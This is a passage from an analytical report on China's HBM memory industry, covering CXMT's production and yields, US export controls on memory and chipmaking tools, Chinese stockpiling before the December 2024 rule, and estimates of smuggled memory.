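| 25 November | Downing | No Chinese maker has HBM in volume |
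| 7 December | EconoTimes | Limited production is under way |

The accounts differ mostly over what counts as production. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* was the first report. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* used the term "risk production", which in the industry means a trial run that a company starts before it has fully proved its process. Such a run can yield samples for customers while the company prepares to sell in larger numbers, so all these accounts could be true, though none of them describes volume production.

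Reuters gives the best evidence, because its reporters spoke to two people who knew CXMT's plans. They said CXMT's yields were 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. One said that in tests the new memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT had also sent customers a second version, with changes meant to improve the yield. EconoTimes names Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon as recipients of samples in October. It also reports, without giving a source, that limited production has started, which fits the timing Reuters' sources expected.

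At those yields, CXMT needs between 2.3 and 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of working parts, if their dies are the same size. But it could close much of the gap with fairly small improvements at each step. If all the losses came from bonding stacks of eight dies, a yield of 25 percent would mean that 84 percent of bonds succeeded, and a yield of 70 percent would mean that 96 percent did. Raising the success rate of each bond by those 12 percentage points would nearly triple CXMT's output from the same number of wafers.

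XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan, makes HBM wafers for Huawei, and another Chinese firm, SJSemi, packages them. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues described the two firms' capacity as suitable only for research and development. Epoch AI assumes in its forecasts that XMC produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. Huawei now ships chips with own-brand HBM but, as Downing notes, has not named the manufacturer, so XMC's output is hard to judge.

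Estimates of total Chinese production also vary widely. AI Frontiers guessed that China would make about 7 million HBM units in 2026, enough for 600,000 AI chips with eight stacks each after allowing for failures. Epoch AI later estimated that about 240,000 Huawei chips would use Chinese HBM, with four stacks each, or roughly a million stacks in total. Huawei gets most, but not all, of China's HBM. The lower estimate fits better with the yields Reuters reported and with CXMT's late start on HBM3E.

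### Can CXMT keep expanding?

The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 20 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2028 as it did at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reproduces the forecast and the share of CXMT's DRAM wafers that HBM would take up, from which one can work out the company's total capacity:

| End of year | HBM wafers per month | Share of CXMT's DRAM wafers | Implied total DRAM wafers per month |
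|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | not given | not given |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% | 350,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% | 420,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 500,000 |

The 2026 total matches a forecast by Citrini Research, reported in TechNews' *長鑫存儲產能即將接近美光，中國有望成全球第二大 DRAM 生產商* (2026), that CXMT would reach about 350,000 wafers a month this year, nearly as many as Micron. CXMT is therefore unlikely to run short of DRAM wafers for HBM. But wafers it uses for HBM can't be used for ordinary DRAM, which is selling at high prices and needs no stacking.

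Wafer numbers are also a poor measure of how much memory reaches customers. At a yield of 25 percent, 30,000 wafers produce as many good parts as about 11,000 would at SK Hynix's yield. Epoch AI also assumes a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so wafers CXMT starts in December 2026 would not add to the chip supply until about May 2027.

Forecasts for CXMT have been too high before. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected its capacity for making vias to match Micron's by the end of that year. SemiAnalysis's later figure for CXMT at that date is 5,000 HBM wafers a month, and AI Frontiers' estimate implies that all the smaller makers together account for at most 3 percent of world production. Either CXMT installed fewer tools than expected or it wasn't using many of them.

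The main constraint on further growth is access to imported equipment. Before export controls tightened, CXMT stockpiled many tools, including ASML's immersion lithography machines, which are a generation older than the extreme-ultraviolet machines that China cannot buy. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that the stockpile will last through 2026 or 2027, after which CXMT would struggle to expand or move to newer kinds of HBM. Almost half of the growth that SemiAnalysis forecasts comes in 2028, when the stockpile may already have run out. If CXMT could not replace it, capacity might level off at around 55,000 wafers a month.

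Some of the necessary tools will remain easy to get. Epoch AI finds that American rules do not cover most machines for bonding, cutting and inspecting stacked dies, and that they cover Lam Research's via etchers but not Tokyo Electron's. Tools for filling the vias are harder to obtain, and lithography machines are harder still. *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* (Shilov, 2026) reports that CXMT's expansion depends on getting enough immersion lithography machines. China is developing substitutes. In March 2026, the toolmaker Naura introduced a machine for hybrid bonding, which joins dies without solder. But Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

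The lack of extreme-ultraviolet machines may matter less for memory than for processors. Micron made its HBM3E without them, so CXMT could in principle do the same. Immersion machines can print finer patterns by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower and causes more defects. CXMT would also have to keep its existing machines running. AI Frontiers recommends that the United States press the Netherlands to ban servicing of ASML's machines in China, and SK Hynix's trouble with Hanmi suggests that such a ban could have an effect quickly.

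### How long the concentration may last

Wang estimated in December 2024 that China was six to eight years behind in HBM and would not match the best products of that time until around 2030 to 2032. Tool restrictions might delay China further. He also thought the leaders' advantage would reinforce itself, because they could invest their profits from Nvidia and other large customers in the next generation. Chinese AI chips used only about 1 percent of the world's HBM in 2024, which gave Chinese manufacturers little reason to invest.

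One part of that reasoning has held up poorly. The export controls and the shortage have given CXMT a large domestic market, and it produced HBM3E samples less than two years after Wang wrote. Matching SK Hynix's yield and speed will take longer. AI Frontiers put the gap at three to four years in early 2026. The October samples perform about as well as SK Hynix's HBM3, which dates from 2022, so by that measure CXMT is about four years behind.

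The leading manufacturers are also still improving their memory. In July 2026, Samsung was already expanding sales of HBM4 and sending out samples of its successor. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's published plans suggest that Chinese suppliers will reach a level between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028, which would leave them more than two years behind even if everything goes to plan.

The market for ordinary memory could change sooner. In *中 메모리 반도체 역습…2027년 글로벌 공급 판도 흔든다*, 김 (2026) calls Chinese manufacturers the biggest source of uncertainty in the 2027 memory market and expects them to weaken the established companies' hold on supply. The forecast covers CXMT and YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage, and is more plausible for ordinary memory than for HBM.

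Epoch AI's forecasts imply that Chinese makers will produce roughly 1 percent of the world's usable HBM in 2026 and 6 percent in 2028. In Epoch's model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and 11 times as much in 2028. The estimate combines these ratios with the model's assumptions about how much of the supply each company buys. Even if Chinese output in 2028 were double the forecast, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would make almost 90 percent of the world's usable HBM.

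China's HBM output after 2028 is much less certain. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could increase its HBM capacity tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030, to about 300,000 wafers a month, and it expects XMC and two other Chinese companies, JHICC and Swaysure, to add meaningful amounts. In its most optimistic case, China would start about 600,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2030. That much output would end the near-monopoly of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, even if Chinese stacks remained a generation or two behind.

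The three companies will therefore probably dominate production of the newest HBM until at least 2030. Their ability to deny China usable HBM will weaken earlier, perhaps from 2027 or 2028, because an older-generation stack from CXMT is still good enough for an AI chip. Whether that happens on schedule depends mostly on CXMT's yield over the next year and its supply of lithography machines after 2027.

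## What do today's export rules on memory forbid?

American rules forbid selling modern HBM stacks to Chinese companies without a licence, which the government normally refuses. Stacks inside a finished AI chip fall under separate rules, which the United States relaxed in January 2026. Other rules restrict the tools for making HBM but exempt exports from Japan and the Netherlands, where several of the most important toolmakers are based.

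The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, announced the memory rule on December 2, 2024. BIS had restricted AI processors since 2022, but Chinese chip designers could still buy HBM in large quantities. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS explained that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM and that the agency wanted to slow China's efforts to make such chips at home.

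### The control on memory stacks

BIS keeps a numbered list of goods that need an export licence. AI chips are in category 3A090, and the new rule added HBM as 3A090.c. A product falls into this category if its "memory bandwidth density" is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, where

> memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)

BIS used bandwidth density because chip designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by switching to a larger number of smaller stacks. It stated that all HBM then in production exceeded the threshold. Ordinary memory falls far below it. A DDR5 server module that delivers 51 gigabytes per second would need a licence only if it were smaller than 26 square millimetres.

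The licence requirement covers exports to China, Macau and other countries under American arms restrictions, such as Russia and Iran. It also covers sales anywhere else if the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in one of these places, so Huawei cannot avoid it by buying HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam. BIS's default is to refuse licences to such companies and to approve them for American or other foreign companies operating in China. The requirement extends to software and technical knowledge for making HBM, though not to sharing that knowledge with a foreign employee inside the United States.

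Most HBM comes from South Korea, so an ordinary American export ban would not have covered it. BIS restricts it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. As CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains, SK Hynix and Samsung both use American machines to make their memory. The American ban on their HBM sales to China therefore does not depend on any decision by the South Korean government.

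The rule took effect on the day BIS announced it, but exporters did not have to follow the HBM provisions until December 31, 2024. They could also complete shipments already in transit on January 6, 2025, if they arrived by February 3. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile HBM.

### Which generations need a licence?

BIS did not publish the areas of particular stacks. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* estimated them at 100 to 125 square millimetres, based on the size of the memory dies. Combining those areas with the bandwidths that Ma and Patterson list gives the following densities:

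| Generation | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Density at 125 mm² | Density at 100 mm² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 2.5 | 3.1 | Needs a licence, but may qualify for an exception |
| HBM2E | 461 | 3.7 | 4.6 | Needs a licence |
| HBM3 | 819 | 6.6 | 8.2 | Needs a licence |

The rule controls memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter, which includes all three generations. Memory with a density below 3.3 can qualify for an exception. CSIS gives 3.3 as the point where the control begins, but under the rule it is only the upper limit for the exception.

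The results for HBM2E and HBM3 depend little on the estimated areas. An HBM2E stack would have to cover more than 140 square millimetres to get below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and an HBM3 stack almost 250. HBM2 is closer to the limit. A stack running at the full 307 gigabytes per second would lose the exception if it covered less than 93 square millimetres. Government officials told CSIS that they had meant to leave HBM2 sales open under strict checks. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* also concludes that the rule effectively bans HBM2E and everything newer. The ban directly affected Huawei, because its Ascend 910B chip used HBM2E from Samsung.

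The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets strict conditions for selling the older memory. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country. The company that designed the chip must buy the memory itself, and the exporter must ship it to the packaging plant without going through a distributor. The finished chip must generally be below the performance limits for AI chips, so the exception does not cover chips like the Ascend 910B.

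If an American or allied company owns the packaging plant, the plant only has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the chips to their designer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the stacks inside them before passing them on. If more than 1 percent of the stacks are unaccounted for, the exporter must stop supplying that plant and designer until it resolves the discrepancy. If it can't, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it. BIS expected about ten such reports a year.

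### Memory inside a finished chip

3A090.c applies to memory sold as a separate product. It does not apply once a packaging plant has combined the memory with a logic die to make a chip whose main function is processing. A base die does not count as a logic die here, since it only connects the memory to something else. BIS reasoned that the existing rules for AI chips and computers were enough to control the HBM inside them.

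But those rules measured arithmetic, and AI Frontiers reports that some companies used this gap to get HBM into China attached to weak processors.

A separate temporary licence allows foreign-owned plants in China to keep assembling and testing products with HBM for customers outside China. Under the 2024 rule, it runs until December 31, 2026.

### The tools for making HBM

The same rule restricted two kinds of etching machine that HBM makers use for through-silicon vias. One kind cuts the holes for the vias. The rule covers those that can remove more than 7 microns of silicon a minute, keep depth variation across a wafer to 2 percent or less, and make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. The other kind removes silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the vias. Exporters need a licence to send either kind to any buyer in China. For a longer list of tools, including etchers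 for the tiny capacitors that store data in DRAM, the requirement depends on the buyer and what it makes.

BIS also extended its authority over foreign toolmakers. It claims jurisdiction over a listed machine built abroad if the machine contains even one chip made with American technology, and it tells exporters to assume that any chip meets this test. CSIS notes that this could cover every chipmaking tool in the world, including Chinese ones. But the government is targeting American companies with factories abroad and companies based in allied countries, and it does not expect Chinese companies in China to comply.

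The exemptions remove much of this authority. A company exporting from any of 33 listed countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, does not need an American licence for the most advanced tools made there, unless it has a Chinese parent. This explains Epoch AI's finding that American rules cover Lam Research's via etchers but not Tokyo Electron's. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list, but their companies can also become exempt if their governments adopt equivalent controls.

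Rhodium Group expected Japan and the Netherlands to tighten their own rules in return for the exemption, but some gaps remained. Government sources told CSIS that the limit for immersion lithography machines was the performance of ASML's Twinscan NXT:2000i, so China could still buy older models. According to AI Frontiers, the Japanese government also has less legal power than the US government to block exports to a particular company.

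The rule does not cover some tools at all, so exporting them requires no country exemption. AI Frontiers says the United States should consider controlling three kinds: machines for hybrid bonding, instruments that measure how well stacked dies line up, and plasma tools that separate dies from a wafer. Hybrid bonding makes stacks thinner and reduces their power use. AI Frontiers expects it to be critical for future generations of HBM, so banning exports of the machines would probably hold back China's later products more than its current ones. The Chinese company Naura has its own hybrid bonding machine, which would weaken the effect of a ban.

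BIS also restricts almost all American exports to Chinese plants that make "advanced" DRAM. Until December 2024, the definition depended on the size of the circuit features, with a limit of 18 nanometres. A company could stack less advanced DRAM into HBM without meeting it. BIS changed the definition in December and again six weeks later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A plant now counts as advanced if its DRAM meets any one of these criteria:

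| Criterion | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one memory cell | below 0.0019 µm² | below 0.0026 µm² |
| Memory density | above 0.288 gigabits per mm² | above 0.20 gigabits per mm² |
| Through-silicon vias per die | no criterion | more than 3,000 |

BIS calculates density by dividing the capacity of the whole stack by its footprint, so adding layers increases the density. An 8-gigabyte (64-gigabit) HBM2 stack with a footprint of 125 square millimetres has a density of about 0.5 gigabits per square millimetre, which easily exceeds both limits. The number of vias matters for plants that make HBM dies but leave the stacking to another company. BIS said the January version covered DRAM plants that the December version had missed.

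### CXMT's legal position

Companies on BIS's Entity List need a licence to receive American goods, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. In December 2024 the agency added 140 companies, including XMC, but not CXMT. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earned 45 percent of its revenue in China. Rhodium Group notes that CXMT was also a major customer of Western toolmakers, and thinks BIS was counting on the new equipment rules to limit what CXMT could buy. In May 2025 there were reports that BIS might add CXMT, but AI Frontiers believes the government dropped the idea because of trade talks with China.

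Being left off the Entity List gives CXMT only partial protection. BIS had written an especially broad equipment rule for 16 listed companies, including XMC. In January 2025 it extended that rule to any plant in China that makes advanced DRAM, whether or not the plant's owner is listed. However, this extension applies only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, what the plant produces. An Entity List entry would cover CXMT by name, which is much easier for a supplier to check.

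Adding CXMT to the list might make Japanese and Dutch companies more cautious about supplying it, but would not by itself stop them, because the exemptions would generally still apply to tools they make in their own countries. AI Frontiers recommends adding CXMT and persuading Japan to change its law, and withdrawing Japan's exemption only as a last resort.

The Pentagon keeps its own list, the 1260H list, of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. It added CXMT in January 2025. In February 2026 it published a notice removing the company but withdrew the notice the same day, according to the legal complaint described by Pan and Dey. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) confirms that CXMT was still on the June 8, 2026 version of the list.

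CXMT sued the Pentagon on August 28 over its listing as a Chinese military company. In the lawsuit, quoted in The Standard's *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over Chinese military company designation*, the company denies any military affiliation and says its chips are for civilian and commercial use. It has some reason for optimism, since the phone maker Xiaomi got off the list in 2021 by suing.

The lawsuit will have little direct effect on HBM. The listing stops the Pentagon from contracting with CXMT, but The Next Web's *Chinese memory maker CXMT sues Pentagon to get off US list* notes that it does not restrict commercial sales. Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over Chinese military company designation* (2026) reports that further restrictions could follow from June 2027, and that the listing may already discourage banks, customers and suppliers. A win would free CXMT from those problems but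 leave every export control on memory and equipment in place.

### Memory bandwidth in the rules for whole chips

When BIS wrote the HBM rule, its limits for finished AI chips used "total processing performance" and took no account of memory bandwidth. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip for data centres needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, and lower limits applied to chips with more performance per square millimetre of logic.

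Based on their 16-bit speeds, the H100 scores about 15,800 and the H20 scores 2,368, just below a limit of 2,400 that would otherwise have covered it. The H20's high memory bandwidth did not affect whether the limit applied.

From October 2023, BIS advised chip factories to treat a design with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as likely to need a licence. The combination was only a warning sign, and in January 2025 BIS acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

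In April 2025 the US government made memory bandwidth a criterion for export licences. It told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth for communicating with other chips, or a combination of the two. The government did not publish a new general threshold. In July 2025 the administration changed its mind and said it would grant licences for the H20.

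BIS added a memory bandwidth threshold to its published rules in January 2026, when it eased restrictions on selling Nvidia's H200 to China. Until then, it presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. It now reviews applications case by case if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both criteria, since it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also meet other conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a limit on sales to China relative to American sales.

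At the standard speeds that Ma and Patterson list, the bandwidth limit allows up to five stacks of HBM3E or three of HBM4. Nvidia's Blackwell chips with eight stacks exceed it. A Chinese chip designer normally can't get a licence for a single HBM2E stack that delivers 461 gigabytes per second, but a Chinese cloud company may get a licence for an H200, which has ten times as much bandwidth. The rules are consistent with trying to stop China from making its own AI chips, but not with trying to keep fast memory out of the country.

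### Suspended and proposed measures

In November 2025 BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year as part of the trade talks. The rule would have applied Entity List restrictions to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. AI Frontiers warns that without it, listed companies can keep buying restricted technology through unlisted subsidiaries.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that senators from both parties introduced in April 2025, would use fines from export violations such as HBM smuggling to reward the people who report them. AI Frontiers also supports a proposed 60 percent increase in BIS's budget, to $303 million. Enforcement is a weakness because, according to CSIS, BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports.

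South Korea could gain an exemption for its toolmakers by adopting controls equivalent to the American ones. It had not done so when the rule came out, and CSIS suggests that it might prefer not to. If American law restricts Korean exports, Seoul can tell Beijing that the decision was not its own, which may reduce the risk of retaliation.

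## How much memory was stockpiled, and how much still gets through?

Chinese companies bought roughly 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. That total comes from a single research firm and could be wrong by millions, but there is good independent evidence that they were stockpiling. Foreign HBM has kept arriving since then, probably in much smaller quantities, though nobody has measured the amount well.

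### Nine months of warning

The US government had been signalling for about nine months that it would restrict HBM, according to AI Frontiers, and Chinese buyers stocked up before it did. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, a Reuters story published in Dawn on August 6, 2024, cited three unnamed sources who said that Huawei, Baidu and several startups had been buying more HBM from Samsung since the beginning of the year. One source said China had provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, which was two generations old. Tencent and some satellite manufacturers were also buying, so not all of the memory was going into Huawei's AI chips.

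Samsung was the obvious supplier. SK Hynix had already sold all of its 2024 output and most of its 2025 output, and Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western designers of AI chips (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*).

The news also gave buyers a fairly exact preview of the rule. On July 31, *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China's access to AI memory chips* (2024) cited people who expected the rule to cover HBM2 and newer memory and to come out as soon as late August. They didn't know whether it would cover memory sold together with an AI processor. The press had therefore raised the question of bundled memory, the gap smugglers later used, four months before BIS published the rule. The Commerce Department said only that it was "continually assessing" threats and updating its controls.

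No rule came out in August. On November 27, *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that it might appear the following week, after months of talks with Japan and the Netherlands and intense lobbying by American toolmakers. BIS (2024) issued the rule on December 2 but did not require compliance with the HBM controls until December 31, so Samsung could legally sell HBM to China for four more weeks.

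Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold 7 million stacks in that time. Samsung can't have started making that memory in December, because Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip, and about three of those pass before packaging begins. If the estimate is right, most of the 7 million stacks must have been in storage or well into production before BIS announced anything. The months of warning probably helped make the December rush possible.

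### Where the figure of 13 million comes from

Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in total. They say 11.4 million came directly from Samsung, with 4.4 million bought before December and 7 million during it. The remaining 1.6 million came from other suppliers or by less direct routes. Outsiders can't check the data behind the estimate, which appeared in SemiAnalysis' commercial newsletter in an article that argues for stricter controls.

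Other accounts give slightly different versions of the same figure. AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million stacks to Samsung, with 6 million going to Huawei and Baidu during the months of warning and 7 million to Chinese companies in the final month. This version may come from SemiAnalysis' earlier article *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, which names Samsung as China's main supplier and gives the total of 13 million in the same sentence. The later breakdown is more specific and probably better. Epoch AI writes of "more than 10 million" stacks, but its calculations also start from 13 million. These accounts all seem to rest on one estimate, so their agreement adds little confidence.

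The best independent evidence comes from taking Huawei's chips apart. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had analysed the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip at the time. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025), TechInsights found parts from Samsung and SK Hynix in multiple samples. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung’* identifies the memory as HBM2E, the same kind Reuters' sources had described a year earlier.

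The teardown shows where the memory in those samples came from, but a few samples can't show how much Huawei had. The teardown is evidence against Samsung having supplied everything. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, which could still be true if Huawei got the parts from other buyers.

Huawei's output provides another check. Patel and colleagues expected the company to ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. A 910C uses eight stacks. If the rest were 910Bs, which use four, that year's chips needed about 5.8 million working stacks, at a time when China made almost no HBM of its own. Epoch AI also estimates about 800,000 chips. Patel and colleagues mention a reported figure of only 200,000, which they consider far too low. If that figure were correct, Huawei would have needed at most 1.6 million stacks.

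Customs records might settle the question. AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion, and a sale of that size in one month should show up in South Korea's exports, unless the memory went through other countries first. Neither AI Frontiers nor Epoch AI cites such records. The evidence is strong that Chinese companies stockpiled HBM2E and that Samsung was the main source. The total of 13 million stacks and the claim that more than half of them arrived in December are much less certain.

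### When did the stock run out?

At eight stacks per chip, 13 million stacks would make about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs if every stack ended up in a working chip. Huawei could not have made that many, because other companies held some of the memory and some chips fail during packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stacks reached Huawei and that 80 percent of the packaged chips worked. On those assumptions, Huawei had 10.4 million stacks, enough for about 1.04 million working 910Cs.

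In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei entered 2026 with enough HBM to make another 280,000 910Cs. Its estimate rises to 430,000 if Huawei used smuggled memory in place of some of its stockpile in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the remaining stockpile in 2026.

The two estimates may differ mainly in how many chips they subtract from the stockpile. Epoch AI subtracts only chips Huawei made from late 2024 onward, while Patel and colleagues give production figures for all of 2024 and 2025. The table applies Epoch's assumptions about losses and Huawei's share to both sets of figures. It treats every chip in the first set that was not a 910C as a 910B.

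| | Patel and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production counted | All of 2024 and 2025 | Late 2024 and 2025 |
| 910Bs | 659,000 | 300,000 |
| 910Cs | 653,000 | 610,000 |
| Stacks used, including losses | 9.8 million | 7.6 million |
| Stacks left at the end of 2025 | 0.6 million | 2.8 million |
| 910Cs that the remainder could make | about 60,000 | 280,000 |

If all of Huawei's 2024 chips used memory from the stockpile, it was nearly gone by the end of 2025, as Patel and colleagues predicted. If the chips from early 2024 used memory that Huawei already owned, Epoch's figure is more plausible. The total of 13 million seems to include purchases from well before December, so the calculation should probably include at least some of the earlier chips. That would put the true remainder between the figures in the two columns.

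Smuggling also explains part of the gap. Patel and colleagues assumed there would be none, and noted that Huawei could make more chips if some memory got through.

Other evidence confirms that memory became scarce, though it doesn't show when the stockpile ran out. In 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools, according to Patel and colleagues. A year later, when Chinese chip designers raised their prices, Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its Ascend 950DT, according to sources in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).

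Huawei may have been short of memory for its new chips while it still had old stacks in storage. The stockpiled stacks were mostly 16-gigabyte HBM2E, but the smaller version of the 950DT needs four 24-gigabyte stacks that are at least as fast as HBM3. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Huawei can use the old stacks only to make more 910Cs. Huawei would also find it hard to buy more HBM2E, even illegally, because Samsung has reportedly been scaling back production (Tsai and Li, *Samsung reportedly exits HBM2E under Chinese price offensive*).

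### What has arrived since the rule

The December 2024 rule exempted memory already joined to a processor, and some companies soon used the exemption. Patel and colleagues say they exposed the practice privately in January 2025 and publicly later. By September they believed it had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal, but they warned that memory could still be arriving from other sources. AI Frontiers repeated their judgement in February 2026.

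The judgement did not hold for long. In November 2026, The Information reported that the exemption was becoming popular with smugglers. According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), The Information's reporters spoke to smugglers, Huawei's customers and people who knew the company's supply chain. Samsung and SK Hynix told the reporters that they comply with export rules. The report did not establish how much memory was getting through. Stan quotes the news site TechRadar, which criticised the report for relying heavily on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes or seizures.

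The only published estimates of how much HBM is smuggled are based on company revenues. Epoch AI used the monthly sales reports of two distributors of Samsung's memory, treated any revenue above the usual level as smuggled HBM, and converted it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. By this estimate, smuggled memory let Huawei leave enough of its stockpile unused in 2025 to make about 150,000 910Cs, roughly a seventh of what its share of the stockpile could make. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates enough smuggled memory for 80,000 of the smaller 950DTs.

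Anyone can check the revenue figures, which makes them better evidence than a dealer's word, but they don't show what the distributors sold. A jump in revenue could have an innocent cause. The estimate also depends on the assumed price. If the distributors charged $30 per gigabyte, they sold only half as much memory as Epoch AI calculated. A broker quoted by Stan said that a unit of HBM3E cost several hundred dollars in China a year ago and now costs about $4,000, which is about $111 per gigabyte for a 36-gigabyte stack. The distributors presumably received much less, since the price on the Chinese market includes other people's profits. On the other hand, the method misses any memory that came through other companies. Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative".

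Analysts also disagree about what kind of memory got through. Epoch AI assumes it was HBM3 or HBM3E in both years, but SemiAnalysis described the memory still reaching China after the ban as HBM2E. The difference matters because Huawei's newest chips can't use HBM2E.

High prices in China suggest that smugglers are not meeting demand for HBM. Reuters' sources say unofficial supplies there can cost several times the normal price. The worldwide shortage has raised prices everywhere, so it does not explain that difference, most of which is probably the cost of getting around the controls.

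Smuggling may nonetheless become more important as the stockpile runs out. According to Stan's summary of the November report, Huawei has told some customers that its next leading chip, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. If this is accurate, Huawei does not expect Chinese manufacturers to make enough HBM for the chip and thinks its customers have a realistic chance of getting foreign memory.

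Cost limits how far smuggling could grow. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese makers. Epoch judged this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte.

### What shorter notice would have changed

If exporters had needed to comply with the HBM controls from December 2, China might have received 7 million fewer stacks, or 54 percent of the estimated total. Before losses, that is enough memory for 875,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Under Epoch's assumptions about losses and Huawei's share, Huawei would have had 4.8 million stacks instead of 10.4 million. It would have run out of HBM during 2025 and made about 560,000 fewer 910Cs over 2025 and 2026.

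The real effect would have been smaller. Some of the memory was probably on its way when BIS announced the rule. Buyers who expected an immediate ban would also have tried to take delivery sooner, although Samsung could not have made the stacks much faster. Even so, closing the four-week gap looks like the easiest improvement BIS could have made. BIS required immediate compliance with other parts of the rule, including new guidance on warning signs. It could have done the same here and exempted only shipments in transit.

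The months of public warning would have been harder to avoid. AI Frontiers recommends giving as little notice as possible of future controls, even if that leaves less time to win allies' support. In this case, the American government might not have had to choose between speed and allied support. The talks and lobbying that Hawkins describes were mostly about chipmaking tools and which Chinese companies to sanction. BIS did not legally need the consent of Japan, the Netherlands or South Korea to restrict memory, so it could have issued the memory controls separately and earlier.

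However, a South Korean government surprised by the rule might have been slower to investigate its own companies. Most HBM comes from South Korea, and Patel and colleagues stress that the controls depend on Korean help with enforcement.

Stockpiling is a risk with any control on a part that is small, keeps for years and is worth far more to the buyer than it costs. A bare HBM stack is less than a millimetre thick, so all 13 million would fit into two cubic metres. Based on AI Frontiers' valuation, the stacks sold in December cost somewhat more than $140 each, or less than $1,200 for the memory in a 910C. Two years' supply therefore cost little compared with what buyers stood to lose from a ban, which newspapers had been predicting since the summer. Huawei also stockpiled TSMC's logic dies, and Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking tools. Patel and colleagues observe that Japan and the Netherlands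 often adopt American restrictions on tools six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to rush through years' worth of orders.

HBM loses value as chips improve, so a stockpile can only delay the effects of a ban. The delay was useful to China because the HBM2E that Huawei bought in 2024 kept the 910C in production through 2025 and probably into 2026, when CXMT sent out its first samples of HBM3E.

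## How much AI computing power does China lose for want of memory?

The American memory rule may be reducing Huawei's 2026 output by around a million H100-equivalents of computing power, roughly as much as the company will produce this year. That figure is very rough, because nobody knows how much memory Huawei could have bought without the rule during a worldwide shortage. Nvidia is expected to produce 23 million H100-equivalents, so most of the gap between the two companies would remain even if Huawei could buy all the memory it wanted.

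### From memory wafers to computing power

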